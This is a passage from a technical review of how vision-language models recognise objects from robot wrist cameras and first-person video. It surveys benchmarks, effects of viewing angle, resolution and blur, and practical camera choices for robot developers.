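| Facts about an episode | 53.2% | 51.4% | 80.1% |
| The order of events | 47.5% | 60.8% | 86.5% |

Both models did best on the questions in the first row, which are the closest to recognition. People also got more than a tenth of those questions wrong, which suggests that some are hard to answer from the video or have doubtful answers.

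Seth and colleagues call all the errors hallucinations, but only some of the traps involve an object that isn't there. In one kind, annotators changed a question to mention an object that wasn't in the video, for example by asking why the person left their hat when there was no hat. In another, they changed the question to replace the object in the person's hand with a different one from the same scene. A model that accepts this replacement is wrong about what the person is holding, but it hasn't invented an object. In a third kind, they changed the order of events.

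Among these object-related trick questions, the models did worst on those that took a false detail for granted. GPT-4o answered 54.2% of them correctly, compared with 62.1% of the questions with a swapped object, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 53.9% and 64.9%. If the first model in a chain that proposes tasks reports a knife that isn't there, a follow-up question about which way the knife is pointing also takes a false detail for granted. That question is unlikely to expose the mistake, though Seth and colleagues didn't test such a chain.

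Most of the wrong answers to yes/no questions were "yes". The researchers interpret this as a tendency to agree, which fits how older models behaved on POPE. The test's design may explain part of this, since "yes" is the only possible wrong answer to a trap question whose correct answer is "no".

The test has no third-person videos for comparison, so it can't show that the first-person view caused the errors. VideoLLaMA 3 and InternVideo2.5, whose training included first-person video, scored 58.3% and 58.7%. MiniCPM and LLaVA-NeXT, whose training did not, scored 58.9% and 58.2%. This is weak evidence about training because the models differ in many other ways, but it doesn't suggest that some first-person training solves the problem. The videos also last from 30 seconds to more than five minutes, so a model that samples a limited number of frames may never receive the one in which an object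 appears. This problem doesn't arise when a model reads a scene from a single frame.

### Robot frames with few questions about objects

The images discussed so far came from people, but the Robo2VLM collection of Chen and colleagues uses frames from real robot arms. Its results look the worst of all. Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 37.7% on five-option questions, where guessing would get about 20%. When told to reason step by step, it scored 41.3%, the best result of any model they tested.

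These results contain almost no information about object recognition, because none of the question templates is about what an object is. Software worked out the correct answers from the robot's records, such as the gripper's position, how far it was open and how hard it pressed. Those records show where the gripper was but not whether it was holding a peeler or a pen. The category names can mislead, because the "scene understanding" questions are about which of several marked points is closest to the camera, and the "object state" questions are about whether the robot can reach a named object.

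Qwen2.5-VL-32B answered 71.4% of the reachability questions correctly but only 28.5% of those about the closest point. It did no better than guessing when asked for the direction from the gripper to an object (21.9%) or when asked to match a point in one camera's view to the same point in another's (17.5%). People also found the direction questions hard, scoring 60.0%. A developer can conclude that this model could not judge depth and direction from such frames, which matters a great deal for grasping but much less for listing objects.

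A model in principle has to find the named object before it can answer a reachability question. The larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B answered 85.0% of these questions correctly, or 92.4% when it reasoned step by step, close to the human score of 96.7%. This is only weak evidence that the model usually found the object, because it could also have scored well without using the image if most target objects are within reach.

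*RoboVista* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a broader and more carefully made test. Robotics experts wrote 474 five-option questions about images from robots in homes, factories, farms and operating rooms, from self-driving cars and from existing robot datasets. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest with 56.5%, and Qwen3-VL-235B was the best open model with 51.3%. A language model that saw only the text of the questions scored 25.1%, so the wording alone was little help. GPT-5's score is uncertain because the paper lists it as 48.1% in one place and 55.5% in another.

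Xie and colleagues classify 318 of the questions as perception and 156 as planning. On perception, Qwen3-VL-32B scored 53.1% and GPT-5 scored 56.6%. The perception category covers much more than naming objects. One question asks whether a surgical gripper has clamped a thread, which depends on a tiny gap between its jaws. Another asks which object will come into view after the robot lifts a roll of tape from a pile.

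The error analysis is more informative about recognition. Xie and colleagues examined the reasoning that two models wrote out before answering. Another model suggested the cause of each failure, and the researchers checked it. They attributed 143 of the 474 cases (30.2%) for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to misidentification, compared with 20.3% for the much larger and newer Qwen3-VL-235B. This category includes mistakes about an object's identity, state or location, and typical cases involve look-alike objects or targets partly hidden by clutter. The newer model therefore probably misnamed an object on fewer than one in five questions, which experts had chosen to be difficult. The analysis also assumes that the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer, which isn't always true.

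Three other results from this test bear on how to ask for a scene reading:

- When Xie and colleagues told models to think step by step, all eleven did worse on perception. Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost 11.3 points, but Qwen3-VL-32B lost only 1.6 and GPT-5 only 0.3.
- Adding a solved example from the same kind of task to the prompt lowered the accuracy of all eight models they tried, by 1.7 to 6.5 points. It also made the models more overconfident.
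- Extra training on robot data made no clear difference to the overall score. Robo2VLM-ER scored 42.6%, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model it was built from, scored 43.7%. Two versions of RoboBrain 2.5 scored 45.8% and 47.0%, against 46.8% for the Qwen3-VL-8B model underneath them.

The last comparison is fairly well controlled, since the images and questions were the same for each pair of models. If the low scores were mainly due to unfamiliarity with robot images, training on such images should have helped more. But the extra training may have covered different robots and tasks, or its gains on some questions may have offset losses on others.

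### What newer models score

Google's Gemini Robotics team published the ERQA test in 2025, and companies often quote it as a measure of how well a model understands a robot's surroundings. It has 400 multiple-choice questions with at most four options each, and many of the questions are yes or no. According to the paper on *ERQA+*, a newer test from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, most of ERQA's images come from collections of general scenes such as streets, and only a few show the view of a robot or a person at work. A high ERQA score is therefore poor evidence that a model can read images from a wrist or head camera accurately.

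ERQA+ has 800 questions about frames from first-person videos, including recordings made by robots. All ten models tested on both ERQA and ERQA+ scored lower on ERQA+. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 66.0% on ERQA and 57.3% on ERQA+, GPT-5 scored 59.3% and 45.0%, and Qwen3-VL-235B scored 49.5% and 34.0%.

ERQA+ has harder questions than ERQA, so this drop can't be attributed to the camera. Some questions use formats in which guessing rarely succeeds, such as putting several objects in order. BAAI also removed easy questions in several rounds. In one round, Gemini 2.5 Pro described the main objects in each picture, a language model tried to answer from that description alone, and BAAI dropped the questions the language model got right. The remaining questions were those that needed more than a description of the objects and those for which Gemini's description was wrong. This round may therefore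 have lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score more than other models' scores. It scored 57.3% on ERQA and 35.1% on ERQA+.

After this filtering, only 18 of the 800 questions test object and scene recognition. Gemini 3 Pro Preview got 11 of them right, or 61.1%. With so few questions, its true accuracy on this kind of question could be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. It did worse on counting (42.1% of 107 questions) and on relative distance (37.9% of 103).

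The most recent broad comparison is from October 2026. Gupta, Konan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentVQA*, tested 22 models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, of which 200 concern robotics and 200 first-person video. The questions come from existing collections, and the researchers rewrote many of the wrong options to make them more tempting. A selection of the results:

| Model | Robotics | First-person video |
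|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 52.5% | 67.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | 45.5% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3.7 Flash | 43.5% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 42.5% | 69.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 33.0% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no reasoning | 30.5% | 59.0% |
| GPT-4o | 31.5% | 40.0% |

With 200 questions in each column, a model's score has a margin of error of about seven points, so the order of neighbouring models means little. The leading models' advantage over GPT-4o is much larger, at more than 20 points on the robotics questions and more than 30 on first-person video. GPT-4o had the highest scores in both WearVQA and E3VQA, so the absolute scores in those two older tests are out of date. AgentVQA's results don't separate clear images from faulty ones, so they can't be used to tell whether faulty images still cause extra errors. The 22 models don't include GPT-6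 Astra or the Gemini 4 models.

On AgentVQA, GPT-5.6 Sol gained 15 points on robotics and 10 on first-person video when it could reason before answering. This does not necessarily contradict Xie and colleagues' finding about step-by-step prompts, because they added an instruction to the prompt, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol has a built-in reasoning mode. Many AgentVQA questions also require planning or spatial judgement. Neither test measured whether such a mode improves a plain list of objects.

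Gupta and colleagues also attributed 65% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's robotics errors to spatial confusion. The model got 49% of the robotics questions wrong, so all other causes, including missed and misnamed objects, would account for errors on about one question in six. In first-person video, the main causes were misread motion (39% of errors), gaps in perception (29%) and spatial confusion (15%). These shares are rough because Gemini did the first classification itself and the researchers checked only 100 cases across all five parts of the test. Like the earlier tests, though, they indicate that recognition problems cause a minority of the errors on robot questions.

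Google's Gemini Robotics ER 2, from July 2026, is a VLM designed to direct robots. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that it outperforms other models on ERQA, but emphasises its results on timing. When shown video of a robot at work, the model was 57.4% accurate at judging which fifth of the task the robot had reached. It was 91.3% accurate at identifying the moment of an event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. Both abilities help a robot decide when to move on to its next step. Neither result measures how completely or correctly the model lists the objects on a counter before the work begins.

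### Which comparisons isolate the camera

The published comparisons fall short of a fair test of the camera's effect in different ways.

| Comparison | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues: clear and faulty images | Model, kind of camera | Image faults, scenes, questions |
| Chang and colleagues: two resolutions | Model, images, questions | Number of pixels |
| Lee and colleagues: "I" and "the person" | Model, both views supplied | Wording and questions, not the camera |
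| Lee and colleagues: answer in one view or the other | Model, both views supplied | Which view has the answer, questions |
| Lee and colleagues: one image or both, where either is enough | Model, moment, questions | Number of views |
| BAAI: ERQA and ERQA+ | Model | Images, questions, formats, difficulty |
| Gupta and colleagues: robotics and first-person video | Model, multiple-choice format | Images, questions, skills |

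Only two comparisons in the table keep the questions fixed. One changes the image resolution but not the viewpoint. The other, which compares using either the first-person or third-person image with using both, comes closest to isolating the effect of the camera, but Lee and colleagues discuss it as one image against two and don't give separate accuracies for each view. *ENACT* varied the camera's position and lens, so it is more relevant to unusual mounting points than any test in the table.

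The table omits Robo2VLM, RoboVista and EgoIllusion because none of them compares results between cameras. Comparing their scores with POPE's wouldn't show the effect of the camera alone, because the questions and formats also differ.

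## Wrist cameras and unusual viewing angles

From directly above, a white pill bottle on a kitchen counter appears as a white disc, and so does a salt shaker with a white lid. The labels and side profiles that would distinguish them are out of view, so a model can only guess from the surroundings. An upside-down frying pan has its whole outline visible, but people seldom photograph the underside of a pan, so a model has had little training on that view.

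Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Not all Views are Created Equal*, studied accidental and rare views. In an accidental view, the camera lines up with an object in a way that hides its three-dimensional shape, as when a painting seen edge-on becomes a thin line. In a rare view, the shape is visible but the angle seldom occurs in training images. The team tested nine image encoders on pictures of objects taken from many sides. They found the angles at which a small camera movement sharply changed an encoder's output, then sorted these unstable angles into accidental and rare ones by grouping similar outputs.

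The table shows how often CLIP, the encoder family LLaVA-1.5 uses, matched a picture to the right name. Because the product categories overlap, a product picture counts as matched if the right name is among CLIP's top five choices.

| Pictures | Stable views | Rare views | Accidental views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-made pictures of household products (first five choices) | 68.7% | 42.6% | 3.0% |
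| Frames from videos of real objects (first choice) | 78.6% | 68.5% | 48.4% |

The sorting was rough, since CLIP's groups matched a person's judgement of which views were accidental only 69% of the time, and some of the unstable video frames were blurred or partly blocked. The two causes still call for different remedies. On a scale from 0 to 1, the encoders' sets of accidental views overlapped by 0.52, but their sets of rare views overlapped by only 0.12. Switching models may therefore help with a rare view, but it can't help when a label faces away from the camera.

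LLaVA-1.5 described a dresser seen from an accidental angle as a book, and a mattress seen from a rare angle as a computer.

### The same objects upright and turned

Unusual angles have been well known to lower accuracy since ObjectNet (2019), a collection of photographs of household objects in odd positions and from odd angles. Image classifiers did far worse on it than on ImageNet, a standard collection of web photographs. Angle was only part of the reason. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), a reanalysis, found that cropping the pictures to the labelled object raised accuracy by about 20–30% but still left a gap of at least 15% to ImageNet.

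Computer-generated images allow a cleaner test because researchers can rotate an object without changing anything else. In *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022), rotating objects away from upright lowered the accuracy of image classifiers by 14.5 to 45.5 percentage points.

In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) similarly showed VLMs 51 objects without a background, upright and rotated, and asked each model to choose between two names.

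| | Upright | Turned |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| People, with unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |

Guessing would get 50%, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised little in the turned pictures. The drops are somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers picked nearly half of the turned pictures from those that had fooled another neural network. All these models are now out of date, but their results show that testing only upright objects can hide the problem, since GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash both had perfect scores on those.

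When people saw pictures only briefly, the ones they found hardest often showed an object with its long axis pointing towards the viewer, such as a violin seen from one end. Others hid a telltale part, such as the face of a watch. Neural networks tended to make mistakes when a detail resembled something else. Several classifiers labelled a stretcher a matchstick, perhaps because of its thin legs, although the stretcher's overall shape rules out a matchstick.

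Ollikka and colleagues also cite earlier work in which classifiers did worst on objects turned 90° from their usual position. A camera looking straight down shows a standing bottle about 90° away from the usual side view, but shows a spanner lying on a table much as it appears in a catalogue photo. A downward-looking wrist camera should therefore make standing objects harder to recognise than objects lying flat, though none of these studies tested that on a robot.

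Recent tests involve harder tasks than naming an object. *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) tests whether models can tell if a product has turned between two pictures, and by how much. In *4MT-VLM* (2026), models had to recognise a layout of four peaks from a new position. Their pooled accuracy was 61% when the position was unchanged, 32% after a turn of 45° and 15% after one of 135°.

*ProgressLM* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) used real robot frames. Each model received pictures of a task from start to finish, plus one more frame, and estimated how much of the task was complete in that frame. The table gives each model's error (lower is better).

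| Model | Frame from the same camera | Frame from a different camera |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.6 | 20.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 15.9 | 21.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 16.8 | 30.9 |

Changing the camera reduced Qwen3-VL-32B's performance less than that of the larger but older Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which suggests that newer models handle new angles better. This is only indirect evidence of how well models read scenes, because a model can name every object in a frame and still misjudge how far a task has progressed. The results don't show how often current models misname objects seen from unusual angles.

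### Tools seen from straight above

A study from the University of Manchester provides much more direct evidence about wrist cameras. Tavella, Drinkwater and Cangelosi (2025), in *Fake or Real, Can Robots Tell?*, had a robot arm describe 10 real tools and 10 3D-printed plastic objects, using a camera on its gripper. The procedure was the same for every object:

1. The arm moved the camera directly above the object and took one picture.
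2. A program called SAM2 found the object's outline and cropped the picture to it.
3. A VLM received the crop, with instructions to describe the object in a few words and ignore the background.
4. Software compared the description with a label that a person had written.

The team tested eight open models small enough to run on one graphics card. The table shows each model's average score for real tools, followed by its score for printed objects. Higher scores are better in every column, which for GPTScore means closer to zero.

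| Model | CIDEr | ROUGE | CLIPScore | GPTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 VL (32B) | 1.43 → 0.60 | 0.42 → 0.29 | 0.31 → 0.31 | −4.25 → −4.23 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 1.26 → 0.80 | 0.32 → 0.35 | 0.29 → 0.30 | −5.46 → −6.34 |
| Gemma 3n (4B) | 1.24 → 0.94 | 0.32 → 0.35 | 0.29 → 0.30 | −5.23 → −5.74 |
| SmolVLM2 (2.2B) | 1.19 → 0.90 | 0.34 → 0.45 | 0.29 → 0.28 | −8.69 → −8.35 |
| Mistral 3.1 (24B) | 0.98 → 0.51 | 0.33 → 0.31 | 0.31 → 0.31 | −5.46 → −5.77 |
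| BLIP-2 (2.7B) | 0.94 → 0.13 | 0.34 → 0.20 | 0.32 → 0.31 | −3.53 → −4.44 |
| LLaVA 1.6 (34B) | 0.32 → 0.16 | 0.16 → 0.22 | 0.30 → 0.30 | −3.79 → −5.52 |
| Llama 3.2 (11B) | 0.30 → 0.18 | 0.20 → 0.19 | 0.29 → 0.29 | −3.73 → −4.55 |

CIDEr measures how closely a description's wording matches the label, giving more weight to distinctive words. All eight models had lower CIDEr scores on the printed objects than on the real tools. Qwen 2.5 VL, which scored highest on the real tools, lost more than half its score on the printed ones.

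Some of the errors were extreme. Mistral 3.1 described a black wing nut as a chocolate with a light brown filling. Gemma 3 called a black printed bolt an "electronic component with pins", and LLaVA 1.6 described the same bolt as a firearm with a visible barrel and grip. A proposer given the firearm description might refuse any task near the table, or suggest handing the weapon to someone.

Tavella and colleagues attribute the drop to material and texture, since the printed objects are shaped like familiar things but have plain plastic surfaces. But only the hammer, the screwdriver and the adjustable wrench appear in both the printed and real sets. Six of the ten printed objects are nuts or bolts, which the real set doesn't include. Nuts and bolts may be harder to name from above whatever their material, so the study can't show how much of the drop is due to plastic.

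With ten objects in each set, chance could also affect the results. Qwen 2.5 VL's scores varied so much from object to object that its drop of 0.83 is only about 1.3 standard errors, which could easily be chance. BLIP-2's drop is about three standard errors, which is much harder to attribute to chance. The drop across all eight models is weaker confirmation than it looks, because they all described the same twenty objects.

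Every picture was taken from straight above, so the study doesn't measure the effect of camera angle. But these models could describe at least some ordinary tools well from that position. Qwen 2.5 VL called the tweezers "metal tweezers", which matched the label exactly, and SmolVLM2 recognised the multimeter.

The cropping may have contributed to the strangest errors. A tight crop removes the table, the gripper and anything else that indicates size, so nothing in the image shows that a bolt is far smaller than a firearm. A developer who crops objects before sending them to a VLM could leave a margin around them or state their approximate size in the prompt, though the Manchester team tried neither.

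### Scores that missed the errors

The same study shows that automatic scoring can miss errors. CLIPScore uses CLIP to measure how well a description fits the picture, without consulting the correct label. Its averages barely differed between the real and printed objects, even when models described the printed ones wrongly. The study used the same version of CLIP that Michalkiewicz and colleagues found so poor at naming objects from accidental angles. CLIPScore is therefore a poor check on descriptions of objects that CLIP can't recognize.

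GPTScore uses a language model to compute how likely a description is, given the correct label. LLaVA 1.6's firearm description scored −3.86, close to LLaVA's average of −3.79 for real tools and well above its average of −5.52 for printed objects. Tavella and colleagues suggest that the description's fluency and detail inflated the score.

ROUGE counts how many of the label's words the description contains. Four of the eight models had higher ROUGE scores on the printed objects, although their CIDEr scores fell. The labels may explain some of this, because all the printed objects have labels such as "plastic green nut", and a description can match the material and colour while naming the wrong object.

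CIDEr was the most sensitive score, but it isn't an error rate. The exact answer "metal tweezers" scored 5.00, while "orange and black multimeter" scored 4.35 because the label also included the word "digital". Qwen 2.5 VL's average of 1.43 could come from a few exact matches and many wrong names, or from many correct names worded differently from the labels. With only twenty objects, a person can mark each name right or wrong in a few minutes, and the result is easier to interpret than any of these scores.

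### Choosing and combining views

A robot that can't identify an object from above can move its arm and look again. Tavella, Drinkwater and Cangelosi (2026) tested this in *More Views, More Problems?* with the same model of robot and a similar set of real and printed objects. The arm took one picture from straight above and several from positions on a dome around the object. Qwen 2.5 VL and GPT-4.1 described each picture separately.

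Qwen 2.5 VL's descriptions scored higher from the best view than from above for up to 70% of the real objects. In one case, a better view changed "metal tongs" to the correct "metal tweezers". But the researchers picked the view whose description best matched the correct label, which a robot at work doesn't have.

This way of choosing also inflates the benefit. Suppose ten angles, including the one from above, are equally good, and a model's wording varies at random from picture to picture. If no two descriptions score the same, the best of the other nine will beat the one from above 90% of the time. The 70% therefore shows that one of the other views often has a better description, but doesn't prove that the angle made it better.

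Without the labels, the average score across all views was often lower than the score for the view from above, so a randomly chosen second view may be worse than the first. The researchers also had GPT-4.1 merge the descriptions into one, which generally gave better results than the average view. For example, it turned "red and yellow pliers" into "insulated combination pliers". But for one of the printed objects, a wing nut, it merged several poor descriptions into "Black three-blade boat propeller".

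Merging can make such errors worse because the descriptions aren't independent. If one model misreads the same unfamiliar object from five sides, its five descriptions may agree and still be wrong. GPT-4.1 received only the text, so it could not check the descriptions against the images.

VLMs are not yet reliable at choosing the best view. In *CrossView* (2026), they picked the best camera for a given action only 20–35% of the time. They also struggle to tell how a camera moved between two pictures. In *Lost in Space?* (2026), the best models did worse at this than SIFT, a much older method that matches small patches of the two images, and many scored below chance. A robot arm doesn't need a model for this, because its joint sensors already record how the wrist camera moved.

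### Camera height and lens

A developer may also be able to change where the camera sits or which lens it uses. *ENACT* tested these choices most systematically, using a simulator to show the same household activities through different cameras. The researchers gave GPT-5 mini 300 questions for each set-up. In half of them (the "forward" task), the model received an ordered list of changes, such as a door opening, and had to put shuffled pictures in the matching order. In the other half (the "inverse" task), it received the pictures in order and had to put the shuffled changes in order. The score is the share of neighbouring steps in the right order.

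| Change from a normal camera at a height of 1.75 m | Effect on GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|
| Camera 0.5 m higher | 0.13 lower on the forward task; no clear change on the inverse task |
| Camera 0.25 m lower | No clear change |
| Slightly narrower view | No clear change |
| Much wider view, or a fisheye lens | Clearly worse on both tasks |
| More or less realistic rendering | No clear change |

The researchers conclude that models are biased towards human viewpoints, since a camera at 1.5 m is within the range of human eye height and one at 2.25 m is not. But some of the losses may come from objects appearing smaller rather than from an unfamiliar view. All the images were 512 × 512 pixels, so a wider lens or a camera farther from the table left fewer pixels for each object.

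The results also concern the order of events, and a model could name everything in two pictures correctly but put them in the wrong order, or get the order right without recognising every object. The lowest camera was 1.5 m up, far above where a wrist camera usually works. The researchers didn't go lower because objects that mattered to the questions would have dropped out of view.

In simulations for *Rethinking Camera Choice* (2026), by contrast, robot control programs trained with fisheye wrist cameras succeeded about five percentage points more often than programs trained with normal ones, even when an external camera was also available. GPT-5 mini received fisheye pictures without any such training. A wrist camera with a wide lens may therefore work well for the program that moves the arm but poorly for a VLM. Software can straighten a fisheye picture before the VLM receives it, or crop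 it to the less distorted centre.

Training on robot images helps only with the camera views used in training. *AnyCamVLA* (2026) cites tests in which changing the viewpoint cut the success rate of robot control programs from over 90% to below 30%. These programs are built from VLMs, so training a VLM on robot images doesn't by itself make it reliable from new angles.

### When closeness outweighs an odd angle

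Some evidence favors the wrist camera. *ROVER* tested three methods of using a VLM to follow a robot's work in 543 videos of simulated kitchens. The model described each frame and estimated how much of the task was complete. All three methods did better with the wrist view than with the fixed cameras to the left and right, probably because the arm or other objects sometimes blocked the fixed cameras.

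This comparison is better controlled than most because only the camera changed, while the kitchen, task and questions stayed the same. It favours the wrist camera for questions about whether the gripper has reached or grasped an object. It is weaker evidence about scene reading, because the prompt named the object and the model didn't have to identify it unaided. The main results also come from Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose model family did best with turned objects in the test by Ollikka and colleagues, so another model might have lost more accuracy from the unusual angle.

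A wrist camera can show an object in more detail because it can get closer to it. In an image 640 pixels wide with a 60° field of view, a 15 cm peeler seen side-on from 1.5 m away is about 55 pixels long. That is less than two visual tokens in a model such as Qwen3.8, where each token covers 32 × 32 pixels. From 30 cm away, the same peeler is about 277 pixels long, or nearly nine tokens, and covers about 25 times as much of the image.

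A closer view helps when the identifying feature is visible but small, such as the slot in the peeler's blade, but not when the feature faces away from the camera. Moving the camera from 1.5 m to 30 cm above the pill bottle only makes its white lid look larger. For flat tools on a table, a close view from above is therefore probably better than a distant view from the side, but the distant side view may be better for upright bottles, jars and mugs.

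The wrist camera also has to point at the right place. In *Eye, Robot* (2025), a control program with only a wrist camera did very well when the camera could see the eraser it had to pick up, but much worse when it needed to search for its target. With only an external camera, the program often touched the eraser but never grasped it, because the picture showed too little detail. The final approach was less accurate with both cameras than with the wrist camera alone. Duan and colleagues similarly found no consistent benefit from adding a head camera to wide-angle wrist cameras.

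These results are for programs that move an arm. A scene reading has to cover the whole counter, so it depends more on seeing every object than on seeing one in detail. A reasonable approach is to list the objects from a wider view, then use the wrist camera to check any that matter to the task.

### What to try

The most promising remedy is to move the camera and look again, and the size of the movement should depend on the problem. An accidental view exists only while the camera and the object are lined up, so a small movement is enough to remove it. Tilting the wrist by 20° or 30° may be enough to show the side of the pill bottle. A rare view needs a larger movement towards the angle from which people usually photograph the object. *ActiveVLA* (2026) describes a robot system that builds a 3D model of the scene, chooses viewpoints where less is hidden and zooms in on important areas.

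The failures in Manchester suggest keeping the readings from different views separate. If the view from above gives "salt shaker" and the view from the side gives "pill bottle", the proposer can treat the object as unidentified until the robot has looked more closely. Merging the two descriptions would hide the disagreement. Agreement between views is weaker evidence, since the same model may make the same mistake twice.

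A standard inspection pose is simpler. Before the model reads the scene, the arm moves to a fixed position, stops to avoid blur, and takes a picture with the gripper out of the way. If the camera looks down at a slant, roughly as a person standing at the counter would, it sees both the tops and the sides of objects. The results in *ENACT* favour familiar viewpoints, but no study described above compares inspection poses for naming objects, so the best height and tilt are open questions for each robot.

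A wrist camera rotates with the gripper, so its pictures may be sideways or upside down. The smart-glasses test by Chang and colleagues suggests that rotation lowers accuracy, since all four models in the results table scored lower on rotated pictures than on pictures with no flaws. Turning a picture upright before the model reads it takes almost no effort.

A robot should calculate its wrist camera's rotation from its joint sensors rather than ask the model. In *RotBench* (2025), Qwen2.5-VL-7B recognised upright pictures as upright 99% of the time but identified a 90° rotation only 51% of the time. The models tested often confused clockwise and counterclockwise quarter turns, so a robot that used their answers to straighten a sideways picture could turn it upside down.

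Telling the model to imagine the picture the right way up is not enough either. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) tested models on pictures of text whose meaning can change when the picture is turned upside down. Many models could read both the original and the turned picture, but their accuracy fell almost to zero when they received only the original and had to predict how it would read upside down.

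Rotating the image corrects only the camera's roll around its line of sight. A mug seen from straight above still looks like a ring after rotation, and the arm has to move the camera to show the handle and the side together.

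## Low resolution and motion blur

Even when a camera faces the right side of an object, the image can contain too little detail for a model to name the object. The object may cover only a few pixels, or the camera may move during the exposure and blur it. A developer can estimate both effects from the camera's data sheet and the arm's speed.

### How many pixels an object covers

The focal length in pixels, f, converts sizes in the world into sizes in the picture:

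f = image width / (2 × tan(field of view / 2))

object width in pixels = f × object width / distance

A camera that produces images 640 pixels wide with a horizontal field of view of 69° has a focal length of about 466 pixels. A pill bottle 5 cm wide and 2 m away is then 466 × 0.05 / 2, or about 12 pixels wide in the image. That is less than the width of one patch in an encoder with 14-pixel patches, and about a third of the width of a visual token in Qwen3.8. If software shrinks the frame to 224 pixels wide before the model receives it, the bottle is about 4 pixels wide.

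Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026), in *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe*, measured how large an object has to be for a model to find it. They gave 12 models a picture and an example of a target, and asked for the position of every matching item. On clean, computer-generated pictures, the width at which a model found half the targets ranged from under 0.3 to 1.28 tokens. They recommend making targets at least 1.5 tokens wide, which is 48 pixels for GPT and Qwen models and 42 for Claude. The pill bottle reaches 48 pixels at a distance of about half a metre, or about 1.5 m in a 1,920-pixel image with the same field of view.

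Newer models can find targets that span fewer tokens. Gemini 4 reached 90% recall and precision with targets 0.29 tokens wide, whereas Gemini 3.8 needed 0.76. Gemini models spread a fixed number of tokens over any picture, so the bottle at 2 m is about 0.6 tokens wide in a still image at the default setting. In a video frame with 70 tokens, it is about 0.15 tokens wide, which is below even Gemini 4's threshold. A robot would probably need wider targets than these thresholds suggest, because the test targets were sharp symbols and the model had an example of what to look for.

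### How far a moving camera smears an object

As Zhai et al. (2026), in *E-VLA*, explain, an ordinary camera collects light over an exposure interval. Fast movement during that interval causes blur, and dim light makes the picture noisy. For a camera moving sideways:

blur length in pixels = f × speed × exposure time / distance

If the same camera moves at 0.5 m/s with an exposure of 20 milliseconds, it travels 1 cm during the exposure, and every edge on the counter smears over 1 cm. With the counter 0.3 m away, that blur is 466 × 0.5 × 0.02 / 0.3, or about 16 pixels long. The bottle, now 78 pixels wide, keeps its rough shape, but the print on its label becomes unreadable.

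Moving the camera closer doesn't help with this kind of blur, because it enlarges the object and the smear equally. Shrinking the image also shrinks both by the same factor.

When a camera turns, the blur is f × turning speed (in radians per second) × exposure time, regardless of distance. A robot head turning at 60° per second blurs everything by about 10 pixels, nearly the width of the bottle at 2 m. When a wrist camera moves straight towards the counter, the centre stays sharp and the blur grows towards the edges. If the camera starts 30 cm away and advances 1 cm during the exposure, the blur at the left and right edges is about 11 pixels.

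### Accuracy at twelve resolutions

*Res-Bench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of changing only the resolution. It takes 1,200 questions about large, clear images from existing tests and shrinks each image to 12 sizes, from 112 to 1,344 pixels along the longer edge, giving 14,400 samples. The table gives accuracy in percent at seven of these sizes.

| Model | 112 | 224 | 336 | 448 | 672 | 896 | 1,344 |
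|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42.0 | 48.2 | 51.7 | 57.1 | 59.0 | 59.6 | 59.5 |
| GPT-4o | 42.3 | 47.4 | 49.8 | 51.0 | 53.4 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 36.2 | 44.5 | 50.4 | 53.2 | 57.5 | 59.8 | 59.9 |
| Kimi-VL | 36.9 | 41.5 | 46.9 | 51.2 | 54.2 | 56.8 | 57.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 42.0 | 48.9 | 50.5 | 51.5 | 52.5 | 53.7 | 53.8 |
| InternVL2.5 | 40.3 | 46.0 | 49.8 | 53.3 | 55.2 | 55.7 | 55.6 |
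| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 36.3 | 43.6 | 47.2 | 50.3 | 53.9 | 55.1 | 58.5 |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 33.3 | 35.5 | 37.9 | 38.0 | 39.1 | 40.0 | 40.4 |

Most of the gain from higher resolution comes below about 700 pixels. Qwen2.5-VL and Kimi-VL, which process images near their original size, lost more accuracy at low resolution than LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL2.5, which cut images into tiles. But MiniCPM-o 2.6, which also uses tiles, lost more than Kimi-VL. All eight models date from 2024 or early 2025, so their exact scores matter less than the overall pattern.

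Higher resolution helped much more on some kinds of question than on others. GPT-4o answered 83% of questions about the overall scene correctly at 112 pixels and 80% at 1,344. On questions about the attributes of a single object, its accuracy rose from 37% to 59% and Kimi-VL's from 24% to 63%, though there were apparently only 41 such questions. On questions about documents, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 21% to 84%.

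A robot developer who checks a low-resolution stream by asking "What room is this?" could get correct answers from a model that can't read the label on a pill bottle. None of the questions in *Res-Bench* asked for a complete list of objects, so it doesn't show how many small objects a model misses at each image size.

### Blur, noise and compression

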